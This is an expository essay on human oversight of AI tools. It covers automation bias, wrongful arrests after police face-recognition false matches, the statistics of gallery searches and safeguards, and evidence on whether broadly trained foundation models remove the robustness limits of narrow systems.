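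Both experiments suggest that expertise protects people, at least partly, but using a system may also erode that expertise, as Bainbridge warned. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish clinics that had introduced an AI program for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the program, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

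### When people and machines do better together

The radiologists' results might suggest using either the person or the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that idea across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Both figures are adjusted for small samples.

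The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, beating the people by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
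|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If people and AI err independently, at least one of them is right about 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews. People came close to that limit on the birds because they usually knew when to prefer their own answer, but they fell short on the reviews, where they overruled the AI when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust the AI.

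This seems encouraging for out-of-scope use, where the person often does better than the AI, but these experiments compare performance on whole tasks. The staff using the load forecaster do better than it only on the few days outside its domain, and they have to recognise those days to benefit. In the experiments on birds and reviews, some participants saw how accurate the AI was on that type of case. Users seldom have this information near the edge of a domain.

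Newer evidence shows the same pattern for generative AI, although it bears only indirectly on narrow systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 420 papers and found that people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the job, though the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. They also used AI agents to select the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

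### How a police face search works

Detectives have a harder job than the students in the simulator, because they have no gauge that is always right. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), from a Florida lawsuit, explains how a search works. Software turns the picture of the unknown person, called the *probe*, into a set of numbers called a template. It compares this template with that of every photograph in a database, called the *gallery*, and gives each comparison a *similarity score*. It then returns a list of candidates ranked by score, which may include dozens or even hundreds of faces.

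A score of 93 percent measures how close two templates are, not the chance that the pictures show the same person. The software looks for the most similar faces in the gallery, and some face is always the most similar. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, every candidate is innocent, and the top one may still look a lot like the culprit.

When a search returns every candidate above a threshold, as Rekognition's does, a larger gallery makes a false match more likely. If each photograph of the wrong person has a one-in-a-million chance, f, of passing, a search of a million photographs returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. Florida's police database, FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, so a search there would return about 38 false matches on average at the same f. To keep the chance of any false match below 1 percent, f would have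 to be about one in 3.8 billion.

The chance that a particular candidate is guilty also depends on how often the culprit is in the gallery. Suppose that he is among the million photographs in half of all searches, and that the software finds him in 90 percent of those. A hundred searches then produce about 45 correct candidates and 100 false ones, so a candidate has about a 31 percent chance of being the culprit. That is a useful lead, but a detective who arrested every candidate would usually arrest the wrong person.

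The value of f also varies with the picture and the person. Low resolution, poor light, shadows and a turned head leave less information in the template. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that when algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false-match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In searches of American mugshots, many algorithms produced more false matches for black women, though some of the most accurate ones showed little difference. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, published by Eurasia Review, reports that performance in NIST's continuing tests varies with the algorithm, the conditions and the group. If f rises tenfold in the example above, the chance of a false match goes from 63 percent to over 99.99 percent.

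Police could reduce errors by rejecting bad pictures, but the Las Vegas force often searched with pictures it had labelled unsuitable. A reviewer can't reliably make up for a bad picture by looking more closely. The ACLU of Florida cites an average error rate of about 30 percent for professional face examiners on simulated searches, and detectives usually have less training than these examiners.

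### Dillon, Richardson and Lipps

This account comes from the Florida complaint of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, and no court has yet tested his allegations. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through FACES and reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match".

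The restaurant's manager had told police that the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon said on the phone that he had never visited the city, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The lead officer still applied for a warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. The department's policy described face-search results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to identify suspects by other means as well, but did not specify what further evidence they needed.

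The same sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson over a stolen car sold in Jacksonville in April 2025. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that the face search software rated him an 85 percent match. He lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the case. The sheriff's office denies that the face search decided the matter, but Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up.

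Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, had never been to North Dakota when police in Fargo sought her arrest for bank fraud. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, a facial recognition search had matched her to surveillance video, and an officer then appears to have compared the suspect only with her social media accounts and driving licence. She was arrested in July 2025 and released on Christmas Eve, after her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Fargo's police chief pointed out that prosecutors had also found enough evidence to charge her. Their review therefore also missed the error.

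The ACLU of Florida counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on a false match. This is a minimum, since it leaves out cases that never became public. The cases show that several people in succession can fail to stop an error. FACES alone processes more than 8,000 searches a month, but nobody has published how many lead to arrests or how many of those arrests are mistaken, so it is unclear how often this happens.

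### A line-up that repeats the search

In more than half of the 15 cases, police showed a witness a photo line-up and the witness picked the wrong person. The software had picked the suspect because he resembled the culprit, and the witness was looking for the same resemblance. The witness's choice was therefore not independent confirmation, even though the witness had been there and knew nothing about the software.

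The other photographs in a line-up increase the risk of misidentification when the suspect is only a lookalike. Police usually choose photographs of innocent people who look like the suspect, so that he doesn't stand out. These people will tend to look less like the real culprit than the suspect does, so the innocent suspect is probably the closest match. In Dillon's case, the restaurant manager wrote that she was "100%" sure, more than two months after the event. She had seen the suspect before but had not watched him approach the girl, and nobody showed the girl the photographs.

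An invented example shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose a candidate has a 31 percent chance of being the culprit, or odds of 45 to 100, and a witness picks the culprit 60 percent of the time when he is in the line-up.

| How police found the suspect | Chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent | How much a pick multiplies the odds | Chance that he is guilty after a pick |
|---|---|---|---|
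| A clue unrelated to his looks | 5% | 60/5 = 12 | 84% |
| A face search | 40% | 60/40 = 1.5 | 40% |

The witness is equally careful in both rows. The second line-up is weaker because the witness's memory and the search are likely to make the same mistake. A detective who treats it like the first will think the case is more than twice as strong as it is.

An officer who compares the two photographs by eye has the same problem. The software searches for similar faces, so a resemblance confirms only that the search worked. An alibi, a bank record or a fingerprint can provide a separate check, because the software did not use it to choose the candidate.

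### The police case for face recognition

Human checks can work much better when officers have information that the software did not use. In 2026, police in Western Australia tried live face recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of people the police are looking for. Eurasia Review reports that the police scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. They made 79 arrests in the first three months. Under the force's rules, an alert alone is not grounds for arrest, and an officer has to confirm the match before stopping anyone.

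The police published an error rate of 0.0009 percent, which is eight errors divided by 905,000. That rate is relevant to someone walking past the camera, but an officer deciding whether to act on an alert needs the share of alerts that were wrong, which was eight out of 209, or 3.8 percent. Both rates are low, and the alerts were far more accurate than the candidates in the invented example above.

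The task is also easier than identifying a stranger in old footage. The person on the list already has a name, and the officer meets the passer-by face to face and can ask for identification, so the officer can discover a wrong match in minutes. When police search for an unknown culprit, the person who could correct the mistake may be 300 miles away, and the police may not believe him.

The share of alerts that were wrong, 3.8 percent, could rise sharply elsewhere. If police used the same cameras where a tenth as many wanted people walked past, they would get about 20 correct alerts and still about eight wrong ones. Roughly 29 percent of alerts would then be wrong, with no change in the software. The published figures do not include wanted people whom the cameras missed.

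### Checks that nobody passed on

A reviewer can catch an error and still fail to prevent harm. In the case that Jiao and colleagues classed as a robustness failure, a camera system at Kenwood High School near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun on October 20, 2025, and raised an alarm. The school district's security staff reviewed the picture, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal, who did not realise this, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local force. Armed officers then handcuffed the 16-year-old student.

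The human check was correct, but it did not protect the student because the police response did not wait for it. How often reviewers spot mistakes is therefore an incomplete measure of oversight. A simple change would be to send the alert to the principal and the police only after a reviewer confirms it. With a real gun, however, this would delay the response, so the school would have to decide how many extra seconds it could accept.

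Dillon's complaint describes a similar gap. The lead officer requested records from automatic number-plate cameras, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident or the days around it. This independent check suggested that Dillon was the wrong man, though not conclusively, since he could have travelled in someone else's car. According to the complaint, the officer left the result out of his warrant application. The judge who signed the warrant was supposed to provide another check, but could review only what the officer chose to include.

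A federal judge in Kentucky addressed this problem in November 2026. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes how a detective in Florence ran a picture of a suspected cheque fraudster through a face search. The search returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Osorio spent about two weeks in custody in January 2025, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had been working in Nebraska at the time. In his warrant application, the detective wrote that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and did not mention AI.

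ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge had to assess the case on the facts Osorio alleges. Other courts need not follow the ruling, but if they do, officers will have a personal reason to look for corroboration and to tell judges where a suspect's name came from.

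### Which safeguards have measured effects

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider this disproportionate. These rules, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, will not apply before December 2027.

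Skitka tested several ideas of this kind in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Some were ordered to verify every instruction from the aid, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Others learned about the two types of automation bias and how to avoid them. The table adds results from two other sources, including a study in which Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots under extra pressure to account for their decisions.

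| Safeguard | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| A second person watching the same display | None detected |
| An order to verify every instruction | None detected |
| The word "Verify" beside each instruction | None detected |
| Teaching people about automation bias | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6; no effect on missed events |
| Making pilots accountable for their performance | None detected |
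| Giving people and AI different parts of the job | Better results on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review, but not shown to be the cause |

A safeguard may still help even if these experiments detected no effect, because the effect could be too small for them to find. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked more and made fewer errors, but those pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

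The Act's emphasis on awareness therefore has some support, though students who had learned about automation bias still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. General warnings may help less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

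The two-person rule has weaker support. Skitka's pairs worked side by side, whereas the Act requires separate checks, which should at least stop one reviewer from deferring to the other. The rule might catch a careless reviewer's mistake, but it protects much less against a good lookalike, because both reviewers compare the same photographs and will see the same resemblance.

Detroit's rules directly address the problem of lookalikes. The city's police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match, and agreed to new procedures in a 2024 settlement. According to Eurasia Review, detectives may not hold a line-up based only on a face search, or seek a warrant based only on a search and the line-up that followed it. They need independent, reliable evidence and a supervisor's review. These rules would have blocked the case against Richardson if the police really had only the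 search and the line-up. They would also have required more evidence against Dillon than his resemblance to a man on a screen.

Nobody has measured how well the Detroit rules work. The three Detroit arrests listed in the Florida complaint all happened before the settlement, which is encouraging. But Kimberlee Williams, who is on the same list, was arrested in 2021 and her case became public only in 2026, so a mistake made in Detroit since the settlement could still be unknown.

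Police could test such rules without waiting for more wrongful arrests. They could take several hundred solved cases, remove the culprit's photographs from a copy of the gallery, and run the searches again, so that every candidate would be innocent. Detectives who did not know the outcome would investigate the candidates on paper, with half the detectives following their usual procedures and half following Detroit's. Researchers would count how many innocent people each group tried to arrest. A second set of cases, with the culprits left in, would show how many guilty people would go free under the stricter rules.

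## Whether broader training removes the boundary

Detroit limits what police can do with a face search result because the search will sometimes return the wrong person. Many machine-learning researchers would rather make errors rare under all conditions. If the load forecaster fails at 42 °C because its training records stop at 35 °C, they would add records from Kuwait and Arizona. With data from enough places, few conditions would fall outside the training data, so the boundary would hardly matter.

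*FETS Benchmark* (2026) argues that foundation models trained on large and varied collections of records can often forecast a new energy series well without any local training. A utility with one year of data could therefore use a model trained on data from hundreds of others.

Opponents reply that a broader system still has limits, and that they are harder to write down and test. The utility knows what its own records cover, but it can't easily find out which combinations of weather, customers and tariffs were missing from the data somebody else used to train a model on thousands of grids. By the rule of 3/n, it takes about 300 failure-free days in each kind of condition to show a failure rate below 1 percent, and a model sold to fifty utilities is used under many more kinds of conditions than a model built for one.

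### Effective robustness

A model may do better on unfamiliar data simply because it is better at the task. To find out whether training also made it less sensitive to change, researchers use *effective robustness*, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on ordinary test data, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on shifted data. The function β gives the accuracy on shifted data that standard models usually reach when they have the same accuracy as f on ordinary data.

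To estimate β, researchers plot acc₂ against acc₁ for many standard models and fit a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) did this with more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*. When they converted each accuracy to Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line for many kinds of shift. Suppose the line is Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = 0.7 × Φ⁻¹(acc₁).

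| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy predicted by the line | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81.5% | 85% | +3.5 points |
| B | 95% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |

Model A is more robust in this sense, but a buyer should choose B, which is more accurate on both kinds of data.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers on shifted test sets, including ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Most techniques for making models robust had little or no effect on natural shifts like this one. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but at best it cut the fall in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. A network trained on 300 million pictures, about 300 times the usual number, showed no gain (−0.23 points). Quantity alone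 did not seem to help, since training on random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

The linear relation also fails to appear in some of the cases that matter most. When Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides, networks that were 95 percent accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent at a new one. Training them on ImageNet first did not make the results more predictable. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse under shift.

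### Variety and the case of CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the web, brought much larger gains. It lost 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, whereas most ImageNet models lost 12.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness, including the size of the training set and the use of language. They trained networks on the same 463,622 pictures with either captions or plain labels, and the captions added no effective robustness. They then compared two training methods on about 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. One network, trained as CLIP was, scored 37.9 percent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 percent on shifted test sets. The other learned from the pictures alone and then from crude labels, which the researchers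 made by searching the captions for object names. It scored 35.7 and 18.8 percent, with similar effective robustness. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the variety of its training pictures.

Varied training data could help in two ways. It might teach a model to cope with new conditions, or it might include the test conditions. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) favoured the first explanation, because CLIP kept most of its advantage after the researchers removed training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures. But millions of other drawings and paintings remained in the data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues used a classifier to exclude such "renditions" altogether and trained CLIP networks on sets of 57 million pictures.

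| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When training included no renditions, accuracy on them fell by more than half, and the relative loss was about the same with 4 million pictures as with 57 million. The networks did learn something about drawings from photographs, since those trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Overall, though, broad training had extended the boundary to include drawings. Records from Kuwait could likewise extend it to include hot days, but they would not prepare the forecaster for something that had not yet happened on any grid.

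This also complicates the measurement of effective robustness, since drawings from the web are common in CLIP's training data but not in ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that CLIP's gains shrank after controlling for accuracy on test data resembling both training sets.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, using six invented distortions that were unlikely to occur even on the web, such as covering a picture with patches of other images. The researchers tested 58 models and 19 people. The best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead. This is good evidence that broader training removes the boundary. However, the researchers picked the best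 model separately for each condition, and a user has to rely on one. One model got 99.8 percent of the undistorted pictures right but only 24.6 percent of the patched ones. The researchers had deliberately made the strongest distortions almost impossible, which lowers the averages. But after training on the same distortions, the model reached 67.4 percent on patched pictures, so it had previously missed much of the information they still contained.

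### Higher averages

Optimists claim that broader training raises average accuracy under distribution shift, eliminates the worst failures, and lets a system detect inputs it cannot handle reliably. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

The first part has good support in medical imaging. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares two models that outline structures such as polyps and skin lesions: a U-Net, a conventional network trained from scratch for the task, and DINOv2, a broadly trained image model adapted to it. They did equally well on ordinary test pictures, but DINOv2 was more accurate on average in all eight shifted test sets. *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?* (2025) also found that specialists were better on ordinary medical pictures, while a general model held up better on difficult, unfamiliar ones. It proposes using the general model as a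 fallback or second reader.

How much a broader model can gain depends on how much performance the narrow model loses outside its original setting. In *NeuroPlast*, a small skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna detected 45.2 percent of melanomas there but only 18.6 percent in Barcelona. By contrast, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports a commercial prostate-cancer program whose AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.91 on outside data.

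Results are less favourable for tables of records, such as those on people's income or health. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine foundation models on three datasets with social, geographic and other shifts. All nine lost accuracy. Those trained on real data did best under shift, but only because they were also better on ordinary data, like model B in the example above. They showed no sign of extra robustness.

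In power forecasting, *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found average errors of 7.7 to more than 14 percent when foundation models predicted solar power, wind power and demand without local training, and concluded that these errors were far too high for running a grid. Other results are mixed. *FETS Benchmark* cites one study in which foundation models matched locally trained models on household demand, and another in which specialised methods consistently beat foundation models on electricity prices in five European markets. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) describes an earlier test on commercial buildings, in which a foundation model outperformed all the specialised models after some local training.

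Comparisons without local training put the general model at a disadvantage, because the other model has trained on records from the grid being forecast. These comparisons show whether a utility can skip local training, but not which model would forecast more accurately during a record heat wave. To compare the two fairly, researchers would train both on the same mild years and test both on the hot year.

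The evidence on driving is weaker still. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares planning systems by how closely their planned paths follow recorded drives in nuScenes, a standard dataset. The recorded car never acts on the plan, so the comparison can't show how a system would recover from its own mistake on an unfamiliar road. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which combines general and driving data, reports highly competitive results, but these come from its developers' own benchmark tests. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) says current methods of this type do not generalise robustly to new vehicles and unseen scenarios, but its developers were introducing a rival system and so had a reason to stress the problem.

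### The worst cases

Broader training can raise a model's average score without removing its worst errors. In *Medical Image Segmentation*, DINOv2 drew a better outline than the specialist model on only 55 to 62 percent of shifted images. On four of the eight shifted test sets, every model had a long tail of very poor results. For some polyp images, DINOv2 marked nothing.

Broad training can also preserve a shortcut. Zech and colleagues warned that a detector for air around the lung might learn to recognise the tubes doctors insert to treat it. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested medical foundation models on small cases of this condition. Most did well when a tube was visible. When there was no tube, none did better than guessing if only a simple classifier was trained on top of the model. Retraining the model itself helped, but of the models that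 improved, one detected 72 percent of the cases without tubes and another 59 percent. More X-rays from more hospitals would not remove this shortcut, because doctors use tubes everywhere.

Differences between hospitals remain a source of error. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models trained on tissue slides and found that all of them strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from. When the models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a slide with slides of other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 models, in which robustness rose with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.69) but no model was fully robust. The variety of that data may matter more than the size of the model. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026), robustness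 was only weakly related to the number of parameters.

### Whether the system knows its limits

These comparisons mostly measure whether answers are correct, so they provide little evidence for the third part of the claim. A system can be right more often and still be just as confident when it is wrong. A user with a good fallback can benefit more from knowing when to switch to it than from having a better model.

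Recall the load forecaster that was right on 99 percent of days inside its domain and 60 percent outside, with 50 of 1,000 days outside. Used every day, it made 29.5 bad forecasts on average. Suppose broader training raises its accuracy on those 50 days to 80 percent. The total falls to

950 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.20 = 19.5.

But there were only 17 bad forecasts when staff, who are right 85 percent of the time, took over from the old forecaster outside its domain. The utility should give up its written limit only if the new model is right on more than 85 percent of hot days. At 90 percent, there would be 14.5 bad forecasts and the optimists would be right. At 80 percent, staff should keep taking over on hot days. But if the new model's failures no longer coincide with heat, staff can't use the temperature to decide when to take over.

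### What more data cannot repair

Broader training makes a system better at the task its designers gave it. If that task is a poor proxy for what they want, the improvement may do more harm. For example, a recommender that promotes posts likely to get replies would predict replies more accurately if it were trained on every social network. Angry replies count too, so it would also get better at finding posts that annoy people. To fix this, its owners would have to change the proxy.

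The same applies when people use an output for the wrong decision. Even a perfect forecast of tomorrow's demand doesn't predict demand at a substation that opens in ten years. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that foundation models can look robust because a benchmark resembles their training data, but fail when the goal or a hidden assumption changes.

More training data can also lack an input the model needs. Suppose two regions have identical weather and calendars, but one needs 8,000 megawatts on a cold evening and the other, which has heat pumps, needs 10,000. A model that receives only weather and calendar inputs can minimise its average squared error by predicting 9,000 for both, and it will be wrong by 1,000 each time. Adding more regions won't help unless the model also receives recent demand or the number of heat pumps.

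### Shifts chosen after training

To settle the dispute, people independent of the developers should choose the shifts after training has ended. Otherwise nobody can be sure that the test conditions were absent from the training data, or that the developers did not prepare for them. *LAION-C* comes close to meeting this standard, but its distortions are artificial and it is now public. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it, because doing so would destroy its value as a test.

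Load forecasting is subject to natural shifts that nobody can train on in advance, such as next summer's weather. Developers of general and specialised forecasters would receive the same local records and submit frozen models. An independent group would then choose grids with unpublished records, wait for heat waves, new tariffs and changes in working hours, and collect each day's forecast before demand was known. It would report the average error, the worst 5 percent of errors, and how many of those worst errors each system had flagged when all were allowed the same number of warnings.

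The comparison should also include the narrow forecaster together with its written limit and its staff, since a utility would be giving up all three. If the general model alone made fewer costly errors than this combination, including in the conditions where the general model did worst, the utility could stop treating 40 °C as a boundary.
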